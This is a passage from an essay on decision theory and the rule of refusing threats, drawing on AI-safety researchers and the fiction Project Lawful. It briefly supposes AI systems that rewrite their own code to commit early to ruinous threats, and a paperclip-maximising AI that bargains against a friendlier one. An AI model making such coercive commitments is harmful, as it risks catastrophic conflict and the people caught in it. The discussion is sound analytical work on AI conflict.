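The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 tons of grain to divide, and Alice has room for only 6. Nash's solution gives them 5 tons each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the grain in the ratio 6:10, so Alice gets 3.75 tons and Bob 6.25. If each adopts the standard that gives them more, they demand 11.25 tons in total, and each regards the other as the bully. With probabilistic acceptance, Bob would agree to Alice's 5 tons a little less than three times in four, but the AI systems in the example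 have not left themselves that option.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who saw the war coming would commit sooner than is good for them collectively, because they would balance the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of being early. People get into less trouble partly because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI system that can edit its own code might be able to commit to such a threat. Kokotajlo claims only that disastrous commitments are possible and would be very harmful, not that they are the most likely outcome.

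### Why being first might win nothing

Readers have drawn from *Project Lawful* the defence that the response to a commitment need not depend on when it was made. If a driver in Chicken announces that she will go straight, a dath ilani is equally likely to swerve whether she tore out her steering wheel a year ago or a second ago. He is also no more likely to accept $4 out of $10 because the proposer has sworn to offer only that. He knows about the oath, but he doesn't have to treat it as a reason to give in.

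Kokotajlo's agents are cowards because they ignore how a threat came about. A dath ilani would ask why there is a timer in the barn. If Bob set it because he expected people to pay, paying him would reward the plan. He had no good reason to hurry if he could have foreseen a refusal.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, criticizes several arguments of this kind in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He quotes a LessWrong writer called Udell, who argued that a bot could beat Yudkowsky in a commitment race only by accident, by binding itself before it understood why doing so was valuable. Presumably Yudkowsky could then give in safely, because the bot had not committed itself in order to exploit people like him. The argument is plausible for a bot that understands its opponent,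 but a race to commit before thinking is likely to produce many such accidents.

Yudkowsky also denies that a rational agent should avoid information. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes updateless agents who avoid learning about their opponents to keep their bargaining power. Yudkowsky commented that he did not recognize this description, since an updateless agent can respond to whatever it learns. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if someone would accept a loss to punish it for learning.

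Martín Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, and said he had exaggerated its fear to illustrate his point. But the agent still has to decide beforehand which of its acts will depend on what it learns. If a driver lets his choice depend on his opponent's, he can avoid a crash, but she can exploit him by committing to go straight. If he ignores her choice, she can't exploit him that way, but they may crash. He can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because what he has learned will influence that decision too.

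Soto illustrates the conflict with a bet. Somebody tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives you $1,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $450 on average. She could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, counting even as heads and odd as tails. Anyone who calculates the digit first, and then pays only if paying helps from then on, loses the benefit of the bet. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations, and nobody can tell in advance which facts will be harmful to know.

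One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent always acts on the results of its own calculations and is updateless only about what it observes. Thinking would then never hurt the agent, so it would have no reason to commit early. Soto replied that this works well if every agent does it. If only some do, the others may still gain by committing early and relying on those agents to work out that they should give in.

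### The same argument from the other side

The dath ilani defence assumes that the threatener will take the target's policy of refusal as given and adapt to it. But the target ignores the threatener's commitment because yielding to it would give her a reason to make it, and she can ignore his policy for the same reason.

DiGiovanni argues that a policy of making fair demands, and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents follow it or the other side chooses the best response to your policy. He sees no reason to be confident that the other side will do so, since you are deliberately not choosing the best response to theirs. If someone tells a demander to ask for less because the target has committed to refusing high demands, she can reply that the target should accept because she has committed to making one. Two updateless drivers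 who ignore each other's decisions are playing an ordinary game of Chicken, in which they choose simultaneously. Each has a reason to go straight if their prior beliefs make it likely enough that the other will swerve.

A commenter on Soto's essay used HawkBot, a program that always goes straight, to pose the problem. The best response to HawkBot is to swerve. But if people know that you swerve for HawkBot, they have a reason to turn themselves into HawkBots before they meet you. If you never swerve for it, you are practically a HawkBot yourself, and you will crash into other HawkBots.

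The problem also appears in a simple game. A threatener wants 1 from a target, and if she carries out her threat, they each lose 10. The target can adopt a policy of ignoring threats or yielding to them. The threatener can commit herself to the threat regardless of his policy, or she can find out his policy first and threaten him only if she would gain from it. The table gives the target's result first and the threatener's second.

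| | Commit regardless | Threaten only if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Yield | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations of policies are equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing policy alone. In the one that dath ilani expect, the target ignores threats and the threatener threatens only if it pays. He would lose 1 by yielding, and she would lose 10 by committing regardless. In the other, he yields and she commits regardless. He would lose 10 instead of 1 by ignoring her, and she already gets 1, the most she can get. In the third combination, both are stubborn, and either would gain by giving way. In the fourth, he yields to someone who threatens only if it pays, and he could save 1 by ignoring her.

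The order in which the players see each other's policies can decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose the target sees that the threatener has already committed to her threat, whatever his policy is. If he considers only his best response, he yields, because yielding gives him −1 and refusing gives him −10. If the threatener instead sees first that he ignores threats, she leaves him alone, because that gives her 0 and threatening him gives her −10. Each player would therefore prefer to have their own policy seen without looking at the other's. So we can't conclude that there will be no threats just because both players are rational.

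### What might favour refusal?

The equilibrium without threats is more stable than the other in one respect. Threatening only if it pays is never worse for the threatener than committing regardless, and it is better by 10 against a target who ignores threats, so it weakly dominates committing regardless. Game theorists often distrust equilibria that depend on a weakly dominated policy, because a small chance of a surprise can destroy them. If one target in a hundred ignores threats, a threatener who commits regardless averages 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, while one who threatens only if it pays averages 0.99. If threateners therefore switch to threatening only if it pays, targets do better by ignoring threats. Neither of the target's policies is weakly dominated, because each is better than the other against one kind of threatener.

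This is a good argument for refusal if checking lowers the threatener's payoff only slightly. If learning a target's policy lowers it by 0.2, her average falls to 0.79, and she does better to commit without checking. She also loses bargaining power by checking, since a target who knows she will look has a reason to make his refusal visible. In a commitment race, she commits early to avoid that.

The best policy for each side depends on whom it expects to meet. If the target ignores threats, he loses 10 to each threatener who commits regardless and nothing to the rest. If he yields, he loses 1 to every threatener. Ignoring threats is better only if fewer than one in ten threateners commits regardless. A threatener who can't check whether targets will yield gains from committing only if more than ten in eleven do. Soto thinks the central problem is that agents disagree about such proportions.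 Agents with different prior beliefs may each do what looks best to them and still crash, and being updateless doesn't give them the same beliefs.

Targets could improve their position by cooperating. Every refusal makes threats less profitable, which also helps other potential targets. Targets might publicize their refusals or share the damage when somebody carries out a threat. But threateners could cooperate too, by sharing the losses from carrying out threats that fail. Cooperation favours targets only if they can organize more easily than threateners, which seems likely when a few robbers prey on a large town and less likely when a few large powers threaten one another.

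If both sides know that they reason alike, neither can expect to be stubborn while the other gives way. Under FDT, each would treat its own choice as settling the other's, and so would avoid a policy that is disastrous when both adopt it. DiGiovanni doubts that real agents would be so alike. Two agents that follow FDT might still differ in how they model the situation or in what evidence about their opponent they notice first. The two sides in the game above also have different roles, so even two copies of one agent would need to know what that agent does as a threatener.

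DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He objects to treating this as guaranteed. Natural selection and competition might favour agents who refuse threats, but only when others can see that policy and respond to it. An agent gains nothing by refusing a threatener who committed herself without learning anything about the agent.

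Soto is also unsure whether selection would favor agents that commit to aggression or agents that always adapt. An agent that commits to aggression based on its prior beliefs is betting everything on them. It wins a great deal if its opponents are meek and may be ruined if they aren't. An agent that always adapts avoids ruin, but others may take most of what it has.

Greater intelligence may not prevent these losses either. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way to avoid them. Soto compares this with expecting a better Go player to find it easier to beat a copy of itself. Cleverer bargainers find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also new ways to get a little more than their share. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. Neither has evidence about real superintelligences, but Soto's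 comparison weakens any argument that relies only on their intelligence.

A procedure that would help both sides may still fail, because agreeing to it changes the bargaining. Yudkowsky's 2013 list of fallback bargains lets two agents with different ideas of fairness settle on something better than a fight. DiGiovanni imagines offering it to Clippy, an AI that wants only paperclips and is negotiating with a friendlier AI. If Clippy accepts, the friendlier AI no longer has to fear a ruinous fight and can risk asking for more. Clippy foresees this and declines, because it expects the friendlier AI to back down without the procedure. The friendlier AI could promise not to raise its demand, but to trust that promise, Clippy would have to verify what the friendlier AI would have demanded without the procedure.

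### Stones and boulders

In discussions of the rule, a "stone" is a player who does the same thing whatever anyone else does. A threatener who has committed herself completely behaves like one. If a stone with "$9" painted on it plays the ultimatum game against a CDT agent, it gets $9, apparently because it can't bargain. A dath ilani would accept the stone's demand only with some probability, as he would if a clever proposer made the same demand.

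One reader asked what this implies for a driver who sees a real boulder rolling towards him. He should swerve, since his policy has no effect on a boulder. But if he swerves for boulders and refuses to give in to threats, people who make threats gain by making themselves look like boulders.

Defenders answer that the driver should consider why the boulder is there. If rain loosened it, swerving won't bring more boulders down the hill. If somebody pushed it because drivers swerve, swerving will lead to more pushing, so he should hold his course or swerve too rarely to make pushing worthwhile. The same applies to someone who makes herself as unresponsive as a boulder because she expects some drivers to swerve, even if she never thought about this one, and to someone who sends an equally unresponsive agent to act for her. For example, customer service staff with no authority to give refunds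 can't respond to a customer's arguments, but the company chose that arrangement and profits from it.

The boulder may look the same in every case, so the driver needs other evidence. A demand painted on it or a person collecting tolls nearby would be a strong clue. He could also check whether boulders fall equally often on roads where nobody swerves. A robber who taught himself to enjoy violence is hard to recognize for the same reason, since that also depends on history.

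Suppose the driver can't tell pushed boulders from natural ones at all. He loses 1 if he swerves and 10 if he collides. If he never swerves, and everybody knows it, nobody pushes boulders at him, but he loses 10 to each natural one. If he always swerves, he loses 1 to every boulder, pushed or natural. He should swerve unless doing so would bring more than nine pushed boulders for every natural one. On most roads he would swerve, and a few people would profit from pushing boulders. Refusal protects him from disguised threats only to the extent that he can recognize them, or when they become so common that he does better to risk hitting the natural boulders.

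Yudkowsky argues for refusal by comparing the target of a threat, rather than the threatener, to a rock. He says a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could behave like one, unless an opponent will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. He concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

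His example adds a third button, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player presses it, both lose 100. An older LessWrong post, *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, credits him with a similar game between a baron and a countess. Suppose mutual cooperation gives them 3 each, mutual defection gives them 2 each, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5 while the other gets 0. The baron defects if the countess cooperates, and presses Nuke if she does anything else. If she can respond to this threat, she cooperates and gets 0. If she were a rock that always defected, he would have no reason to press Nuke, because he would get −100 instead of the 2 he gets by defecting, and she would also get 2. She still benefits from responding to offers, because a deal to cooperate would give them both 3.

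In the May 2025 post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong user tested this claim by imagining a baron who does press Nuke against rocks. The baron wants his other victims to see that turning themselves into rocks won't save them, and he thinks this is worth the loss of "the occasional rock". This makes the game equivalent to Chicken against someone who always goes straight, and the user asks whether LDT agents would really refuse to give in.

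With the payoffs above, the baron gains 3 more from each victim who surrenders than he would from mutual defection, and he loses 102 for each rock he nukes. He breaks even if 34 victims surrender for each rock. If more than one victim in 35 refuses, his policy is a net loss, so he needs almost every victim to surrender. But in the second equilibrium almost every victim does, and there he could do very well.

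Yudkowsky's exception appears to cover this baron, since he punishes rocks at a loss to himself. But he may recover that loss from his other victims, so people like him need not be rare. Someone who meets him gets −100 by behaving like a rock and 0 by surrendering, so the principle of doing at least as well as a rock gives no reason to refuse him. The countess has to argue that her refusal, together with the refusals of others who reason as she does, makes such barons less likely to exist.

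### Has anyone derived refusal from the theory?

Nobody seems to have formalized logical decision theory (LDT) well enough to prove that two agents who follow it would either make no threats or refuse them. When a reader asked for such a derivation in 2024, another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call it an open problem at a party about a year earlier. This is only a recollection, but it is consistent with the published work.

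The calculation for Mechanical Blackmail comes closest to a proof, but it assumes that the blackmailer predicts her target and adapts to him, which amounts to assuming that his policy comes first. If both are LDT agents, a proof would have to show why she adapts to his policy and he doesn't adapt to hers. Soto points out that an FDT agent needs prior beliefs about how some computations affect others, and can end up in a commitment race if those beliefs favour committing without further thought.

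Researchers have better mathematics for programs that read each other's code. A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting something else. DiGiovanni notes that even CDT agents could use such programs. But these games usually have many equilibria. In the nuclear version, the baron could submit a program that defects if the countess's program always cooperates, and otherwise presses Nuke. Her best response is to submit a program that always cooperates, and he then can't do better by changing his. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code doesn't determine whether the players will cooperate or one will extort the other.

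The proof for the ROSE value doesn't fill this gap, since it assumes that costless threats have no effect. Soto reported in 2024 that Diffractor had unpublished results on how an updateless agent could compute a good policy without much difficulty and do well in the long run. These results assume that the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn. In a commitment race, the fact that your opponent has already committed may be harmful to learn.

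Some participants in the debate doubt that a simple solution exists. One suggests that no current decision theory would do well among many different agents who can learn about one another and rewrite themselves, and that most people might do better there than the best simple algorithm.

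## How does the story test the rule?

In the later threads of *Project Lawful*, Keltham plans to destroy Pharasma's Creation, with every world and afterlife in it, unless the gods mend Hell. He learned as a child that ideal agents ignore threats, so he has to make sure that his plan isn't one. If he adopted it in order to make the gods yield, they should ignore him, and he would then have to kill everyone or back down. If he would carry it out even with no chance of swaying them, destruction is his disagreement point (the outcome if they reach no deal), and the gods have a reason to offer him something he prefers.

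He explains most of this in *the meeting of their minds*, a thread in which he and Carissa read each other's thoughts in a sealed room, so each can see the other's motives directly. She now agrees that Hell must end, but the destruction of Creation is the worst outcome she can imagine. Magic has made them both more intelligent than anyone in dath ilan.

### Why Keltham would rather destroy Creation

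Carissa estimates that about one person in ten goes to Hell. Keltham sees Creation as a trade that benefits the other nine at that person's expense, and he would call off such a trade if it harmed even one person in a hundred. He also doubts that destroying people's world would end their lives. He died in a plane crash and woke up in Golarion, so he expects most people who vanish with Creation to wake up in another universe. He sees little reason to think they would be worse off there than in Hell.

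Carissa replies that people in Hell would mostly find themselves in the nearly identical universes where Keltham's plan had failed. His strongest evidence is his memory of surviving his own death. He can't share it with her, because seeing a stranger arrive from another world doesn't give her the evidence that surviving her own death would.

Carissa would prefer to destroy only Hell. Keltham thinks this is harder, because Asmodeus has arranged things so that nobody can destroy the centre of his power without destroying everything else. Even if Keltham had a reliable way to do it, he would hesitate, because Pharasma might build a new Hell. He therefore plans to become a god by touching a magical object called the Starstone. He also plans to release Rovagug, a monstrous god whom the other gods imprisoned inside Golarion, and to attack the structures that hold Creation together.

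### Why he doesn't dull his own pain

The thought of killing everyone he has met in Golarion hurts Keltham. He has enough magical self-control to dull the pain, but he doesn't, because Pharasma might see that as building a new Keltham in order to extort her.

His reasoning starts with a coherent agent, one whose choices all serve a single utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Such an agent almost never changes its own utility function. Suppose it is 99% sure that it should destroy Creation, and thinks there is a 1% chance of learning something that ought to change its mind. If it first makes itself care less about the deaths, it will do what it would have done anyway in the likely case, and may wrongly go ahead in the unlikely one. The change can therefore only make things worse by its present preferences. The agent also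 doesn't need the change to strengthen its resolve, since it can already do whatever it would benefit from predictably doing.

Keltham was not a coherent agent when he made the plan, and numbing himself would have reduced his suffering. But the original Keltham might have flinched at the last moment, in which case the numbing would have caused the destruction. He might also have numbed himself because he secretly expected Pharasma to yield to the altered Keltham, who would then never have to carry out the plan. Either way, Pharasma could reasonably have treated the altered Keltham as a threat made by the original.

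Keltham neither dwells on the pain nor gets rid of it, and he keeps looking for alternatives. Later, when he is wise enough to control which thoughts set off which emotions, he thinks about the plan in a form that doesn't hurt. He intends to feel the pain in full again when he makes his final decision as a mortal, in case that affects how Pharasma sees him. He also declines to rebuild himself as a happier person, because that might take him too far from the original Keltham's reasons for wanting to end the world.

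These precautions are only partly convincing, because Keltham has changed himself in other ways. He expects to keep more of his values as a god if they are already orderly, so he has replaced his conflicting desires with something closer to a fixed set of weights. The original Keltham was torn between the consequences of his plan and moral rules he felt he would be betraying. Settling that conflict could have made him more willing to destroy Creation, even though he left the pain in place.

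The claim about coherent agents also assumes that an agent can get as much by predictably following a policy as by having a preference. This fails if Pharasma ignores policies meant to sway her but makes concessions to sincere preferences. An agent could then gain by turning its policy into a preference, like the robber who trained himself to enjoy breaking arms. She can remove this incentive only by also ignoring preferences that somebody acquired in order to sway her. Keltham therefore has to worry about how he acquired his own preferences.

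### Threats made through somebody else

Keltham needed Carissa's magical resources for his plan, but he did not tell her the plan until she had agreed to provide them. Had she known it earlier, she might have worked out that some of the gods expected Pharasma to give up Hell rather than lose Creation. If she had then helped him for that reason, she would have been using him to threaten Pharasma, who would, in Keltham's words, "look through himself and see Carissa". Carissa would never destroy Creation herself, but she would have been equipping someone who would, in the hope that he wouldn't need to.

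Keltham also wanted to avoid tricking Carissa into serving a purpose that horrified her, so he warned her that he was keeping something from her and tried to negotiate. He concludes that he may have achieved neither aim. Carissa came to him partly because she thought Golarion could not last while it contained Hell. Even if the gods crushed Keltham, she thought, somebody like him would come along eventually. She therefore has her own reason to help him end Hell, and she has to keep it separate from any hope that his readiness to kill everyone will frighten Pharasma.

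The same problem arises over how Keltham came to Golarion. Carissa used to think that a group of friendly gods had chosen where he landed. She now thinks they can't have, because being deceived in Cheliax made him more willing to destroy the world. Putting him there for that purpose would have been a threat by proxy, and the gods ought to have chosen a place that did not look likely to push him that way. She wants to find out who did choose it. Keltham would carry on even if he learned that he was somebody's threat and that Pharasma would ignore him.

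Keltham applies the rule to Carissa as well. He wants to put her family on a ship that might survive the end of Creation, but she worries that he will find it easier to destroy Creation if the people he knows are safe. He calls it "threatish" to leave them in danger to influence him. He might agree to leave them behind for the sake of peace with Carissa, but he would then refuse to let their danger affect his decision. Carissa partly gives way, though she still can't wish that the universe held nothing he cared about.

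Keltham's objection is correct by the working definition of a threat if Carissa would expose her family to the danger only to influence him. But she also thinks it is wrong for people who decide to bomb a city to move their own relatives to safety first. If she would follow that principle whether or not it influenced Keltham, leaving her family behind is no more a threat than his own plan is.

### How would the gods respond?

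In an earlier thread, Osirion, the country that shelters Keltham after he leaves Cheliax, considers sending the Chelish queen a peace treaty. She would have five minutes to sign it before Osirion destroyed her country. The Osirians think they can send this ultimatum only if their ruler really prefers destroying Cheliax to his other options. It would also fail if Keltham were willing to help with the threat but not with the destruction. They expect the queen to sign because she will know that both men mean it.

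Keltham applies similar reasoning to the gods, though he and Carissa have to infer how the gods behave. He guesses that the gods who imprisoned Rovagug were each assured that Creation would remain better for them than nothing, and that they would get a fair share of the benefit. Without that assurance, any of them could have refused to help, or could release Rovagug now. Mortals got no such assurance because they could not destroy anything. Keltham plans to get a "lethal grip around Creation's throat" and then, on mortals' behalf, invite the gods to bargain with him. He doesn't think they can complain, since they made that kind of power the condition for being heard.

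Carissa objects that helping to imprison Rovagug in return for a concession is different from threatening to destroy the world oneself. A god who declined to help would have left the others as badly off as if it had never existed, whereas Keltham would leave them much worse off than if he had never come. He is a blackmailer by the test that compares the target's options with what would have happened otherwise, because Pharasma would rather never have met him than face either option he gives her. But he is giving a warning by the story's test, because he would benefit from ending Creation even if nobody yielded. The two tests usually give the same answer for robbers and mechanics, but they give different answers for Keltham's demand, which is the most important in the book.

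Keltham can't warn the gods early, when a sincere warning would normally be most useful, because they could kill him if they learned of his plan while he was still mortal. He therefore expects to have to destroy the city of Absalom and release Rovagug before he can negotiate. He regrets this, and says that if he could credibly show the gods how events would unfold, they could all move straight to the agreement. He expects to be able to make binding deals with the Lawful gods, who reliably keep their word, once he is a god whose mind they can read.

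Keltham makes himself assume that Pharasma will refuse every demand, then asks which universes he would still want to destroy. When Carissa warns that asking for too much may end the world, he answers that if the likelihood of refusal changes his demands, he is doing it wrong. Some of the gods seem to expect Pharasma to yield, but he plans as if he did not know this. According to one reader's summary, Carissa and her allies deny many of the gods what they want because their values conflict.

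Since the authors decide what Pharasma does, her response is weak evidence about whether the rule is correct. The precautions are better evidence of what the rule would require. Anyone making a sincere demand of an agent that ignores threats would need to avoid changing their own preferences, watch their allies' motives and find out who had put them in a position to make the demand.

### How much can he ask for?

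Carissa wants Keltham to demand only the end of Hell, but he also wants safeguards against a new Hell, and he wants the gods to stop holding back mortal technology and trade. He compares himself to a passing alien who has already done much of the work of destroying an unpleasant universe when somebody asks him to spare it. He sees no reason to work out the worst universe he would still prefer to nothing, because the other side would then offer him that one. He tells Carissa that her feelings might persuade him to accept an offer of 4 in this ultimatum game, but not one of 0.01.

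Carissa asks Keltham to separate two cases. In the first, Pharasma puts Carissa in charge of Hell and can't do anything more. In the second, Pharasma could do more but doesn't want to. Carissa thinks destroying everyone in the second case would have nothing to do with Hell, because Keltham would be killing trillions of people over the size of his share. He replies that anyone willing to accept tiny shares will be offered nothing else, however high the stakes.

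This reply weakens Keltham's claim that he isn't making a threat. Suppose Pharasma offers a Creation that he slightly prefers to nothing. If he destroys it anyway, he chooses something he likes less than accepting, and he has that policy in order to get a better offer. By the story's test, this part of his demand is a threat, just as the vow to refuse less than $5 seemed to be. The most convincing defence of that vow was that a refusal leaves the proposer no worse off than if the two had never met, and Keltham can't say that of Pharasma. He also wants more than the ROSE value would give him. It awards someone in his position only what he gives up by sparing the other side, which would entitle him to a Creation just as good to him as nothing.

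Keltham might accept an unfair offer with some probability instead of refusing outright. If Pharasma offered him 4 out of 10 and 5 was fair, the rule that dath ilani children learn would have him refuse slightly more than one time in six. The children practise with sweets called jellychips and would lose only some of those by refusing, but if Keltham refused, everyone in Creation would die because of a die roll. However, an agent that could predict his policy would presumably never make the offer.

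Keltham partly relents. He says he never meant to demand anything impossible, and he would be satisfied if putting Carissa in charge of Hell were enough to let prosperity spread from world to world. He might even accept a poorer Creation if she asked, but he warns her that Pharasma would then be unlikely to offer more.

He also asks what she would do if the gods demanded that he destroy Golarion in exchange for ending Hell. She says she would agree, because destroying all of Creation would be worse. He points out that if the gods know this, they may make the demand just because she would agree. She prefers a milder sanction for everything except Hell. Gods who obstruct mortals should lose Keltham's cooperation and face a low-level war, and she is willing to help assassinate them. This would keep up the pressure without risking everyone's life over each demand.

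### Agents that care most about the worst outcomes

Keltham also tries to work out why anybody would have sent him. He sorts the powerful minds that may exist beyond Creation by what they could gain or lose from events elsewhere. Some care only about their own surroundings. Others care about distant events, and he calls them Positively-Caring Entities if they have much more to gain from good events and Negatively-Caring Entities if they have much more to lose from bad ones. In his example, a Positively-Caring Entity gets 100 points from the best use of a piece of reality and −1 from the worst, while a Negatively-Caring Entity gets 1 point from the best and −100 from the worst.

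If these minds began threatening and punishing one another, the hopeful ones would be slightly sad, while the fearful ones would go to great lengths to prevent it. Keltham thinks the fearful ones would therefore agree to oppose anybody who deliberately creates what another agent hates most. They would have to agree at a distance, by predicting one another, so they could not be sure the others would keep their side. If there is only a 10% chance that the others will, a fearful mind that gives up a gain of 1 for that chance of avoiding a loss of 100 comes out 9 ahead on average. A hopeful mind that gives up a gain of 100 for the same chance of avoiding a loss of 1 comes out 99.9 behind.

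Members of this alliance needn't share any values. Keltham imagines a mind that cares only about the shapes matter curls into and hates one kind of spiral. It would stop people from being tortured because a future dath ilan would stop others from making those spirals. Creation contains much that many such minds would hate, and he guesses that one of them arranged his journey because intervening that way took few resources.

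He even supposes that a second mind, which wants stories about travellers between worlds to be romances, paid extra to give him several possible lovers. It could safely pay because somebody had already planned his journey for another reason. It would have refused if somebody had arranged the journey only to make it pay.

Keltham admits that this is not a good theory, and Carissa agrees. She suspects that most powerful minds care only about their own surroundings. She finds the picture bleak because the fearful ones might prefer an empty universe to almost anything. Keltham answers that they would be content to leave a universe alone if nobody in it was being tortured, which is why he is giving Pharasma a way out.

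The theory does explain who would benefit from a rule that separates threats from sincere preferences. Carissa would accept almost anything rather than see Creation end, so she can't use its destruction as a disagreement point. Keltham can, because he sincerely prefers it to letting Hell continue. He thinks most people would agree with him if they thought clearly about Hell. She answers that even slaves and prisoners mostly want to live, and that a man from dath ilan is a poor representative for Golarion. If she is right, the rule gives the most bargaining power to the person whose wishes differ most from those of the people he says he is helping.

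### Can an outsider recognize a sincere preference?

Suppose Keltham and Pharasma value the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Keltham | A milder reformer | Pharasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation as it is | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| Creation destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creation with Hell mended | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Keltham prefers destruction to Creation as it is, so Pharasma mends Hell and gets 8 instead of 0. The milder reformer prefers a Creation with Hell mended to destruction as strongly as Keltham does, but he also slightly prefers Creation as it is to destruction. If he vows to destroy it, he is making a threat, so Pharasma ignores him and Hell stays as it is. The rule therefore does reward an extreme preference if it is sincere.

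The reformer now has a reason to make himself hate Creation as much as Keltham does. By his original values, the outcome improves from 1 to 5 if Pharasma accepts the new preference as sincere, and falls from 1 to 0 if she sees through him and his altered self destroys everything. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in five, so she would have to catch such people more than four times in five to deter them.

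If she can't tell the two kinds apart at all, she has to treat them alike. Yielding gets her 8 from each. Refusing gets her nothing from anyone like Keltham, and 10 from each reformer who foresees her refusal and leaves his preferences alone. Refusing is better only if there are more than four such reformers for every person like Keltham. A driver who can't tell natural boulders from ones somebody pushed is in the same position.

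Keltham hopes that his mind will show Pharasma which kind he is. This is at least possible in Golarion, since Carissa can read his thoughts, and he expects Lawful gods to be able to do the same once he is one of them. But his thoughts can't show whether somebody chose his landing place to turn him against Creation, because he doesn't know. Other events may also change what he will accept. He tells Carissa that if Cheliax has secretly had children by him, he will put up with less from Pharasma, because he would not let his own children grow up in such a world.

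Without mind-reading, even people who love each other can mistake self-protection for a threat. When Carissa first came to Keltham's base, her headband made her more intelligent than him, and he was afraid she would use it to wreck his plans. He asked her to promise not to, and said that otherwise he might have to turn her into a statue, at least until his own intelligence had caught up. He was describing what he would do for his own safety, but she had a horror of being a statue and thought he would probably end the world before he revived her, so she took it as one of the worst threats anyone had ever made to her.

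She later explains that people in Golarion don't automatically believe someone who says what he would do without their cooperation. They expect him to exaggerate to get what he wants, so they judge him by the harm he proposes. This is a sensible habit where many people lie, but it makes a sincere warning sound like a threat.

### Aliens who want five dollars

One reader recalls Yudkowsky talking about aliens who demand $5 to spare the universe. The reader doesn't say whether the aliens would have any other reason to destroy it. If they would do it only to get the money, their demand is a threat, and the rule is to refuse.

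If the aliens instead slightly dislike the universe, and $5 would make up for leaving it alone, their offer is the same kind as Keltham's, and dath ilan should be delighted to pay. By his reasoning about fair shares, the aliens could ask for far more than $5, since dath ilan gains so much from the agreement. The two groups might send exactly the same message, and a mistake in either direction could do great harm. Dath ilan would lose the universe if it refused sincere aliens, and it would invite further demands if it paid the others.

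Keltham's demand is some evidence that his main reason for destroying Creation is real, because the gods would remove that reason by mending Hell. It is harder to think of a reason for destroying a universe that a payment of $5 would remove. The evidence is weak because a careful extortionist would pick a demand that matched his story, and some sincere people would accept money as compensation.

The reader who recalled the example found refusal more reasonable after rereading the story. The reader argued that an irrational being that can destroy the universe by itself will probably do so anyway, so it makes more sense to adopt policies that help one cooperate with rational agents. But if paying $5 delayed the destruction by even a day, it would be worth it unless it encouraged others to make the same demand.

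## Does the rule work for people, and what did readers say?

Readers of *Project Lawful* disagree about whether Keltham's rule suits ordinary people, and some doubt that even dath ilani follow it. Part of the disagreement comes from the text's length, about 1.8 million words. One podcaster who loved Yudkowsky's earlier fiction gave up after 200,000 words because so little had happened, and most of the material on threats comes later.

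### Is the rule supposed to be true?

Some readers accept the rule as a correct lesson. A LessWrong post listed "Rational actors don't respond to threats" among the story's ideas that it urged people to turn into essays. The ending favours this view. In one reader's summary, Keltham becomes a god and builds weapons that could destroy Creation, and the gods agree to shut down Hell and stop holding back mortal technology.

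One reviewer cautioned, in a long and mostly admiring review, that writers tend to create worlds in which their own ideas win, and that the story's gods seem designed to make functional decision theory (FDT) important. Another reader compared dath ilan to a story in which somebody has proved that every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. An author could write that story while believing the opposite. Dath ilani similarly seem to have proofs that sufficiently intelligent agents can always learn to cooperate, but nobody on Earth does.

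Others think the rule is right only in dath ilan. The reader who took the shoes scene as a joke about Keltham's upbringing thought so at first. On that reading, dath ilani had worked hard to build a society where refusing threats works, and Keltham had left it without noticing. A harsher reader was not convinced by Keltham's arguments or the narrator's, and said they often made him surer that the lessons were wrong.

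A third group holds that the rule isn't strictly true anywhere. One reader on LessWrong argued that dath ilani sincerely believe they never give in, but that the belief is partly an aspiration, partly a useful story for children and partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Dath ilani make few threats because they are cooperative by temperament and their laws make threats hard to carry out. They also learn as children to defy threats by reflex and to expect their own threats to fail. The average dath ilani therefore never sees the belief proved wrong.

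This reader pointed to a scene in which the rule breaks down in dath ilan itself. The head of the Keepers, an order with the most demanding training in rationality, destroys her own brain to make the government take her seriously. By dath ilani reasoning, officials should ignore this, because if it works, other people will copy her. They give in anyway, as she had predicted.

Such a teaching can work without being accurate. With the payoffs given earlier for the robber, threats lose money unless more than one target in three gives in. Suppose one dath ilani in five would give in, but everyone believes that nobody would. Robbers stay away, and hardly anyone discovers the mistake. But the belief does little to protect a dath ilani in Golarion, where robbers have never heard of it. The belief also depends on people keeping quiet about any exceptions they notice, which the reader thought they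 would do out of public spirit.

### Deterrence and West Berlin

The admiring reviewer also raised a problem for anyone who wants to refuse threats and still deter attacks. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. The reviewer asked what mathematics would let the Americans call this deterrence while the Soviets kept to a strict rule of ignoring threats. He suspected nobody had worked it out.

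The American policy was a threat by the story's test. A nuclear war would have been a disaster for the United States too, and it promised one only to change what the Soviets did. An ideal Soviet leader who ignored threats would have taken the city.

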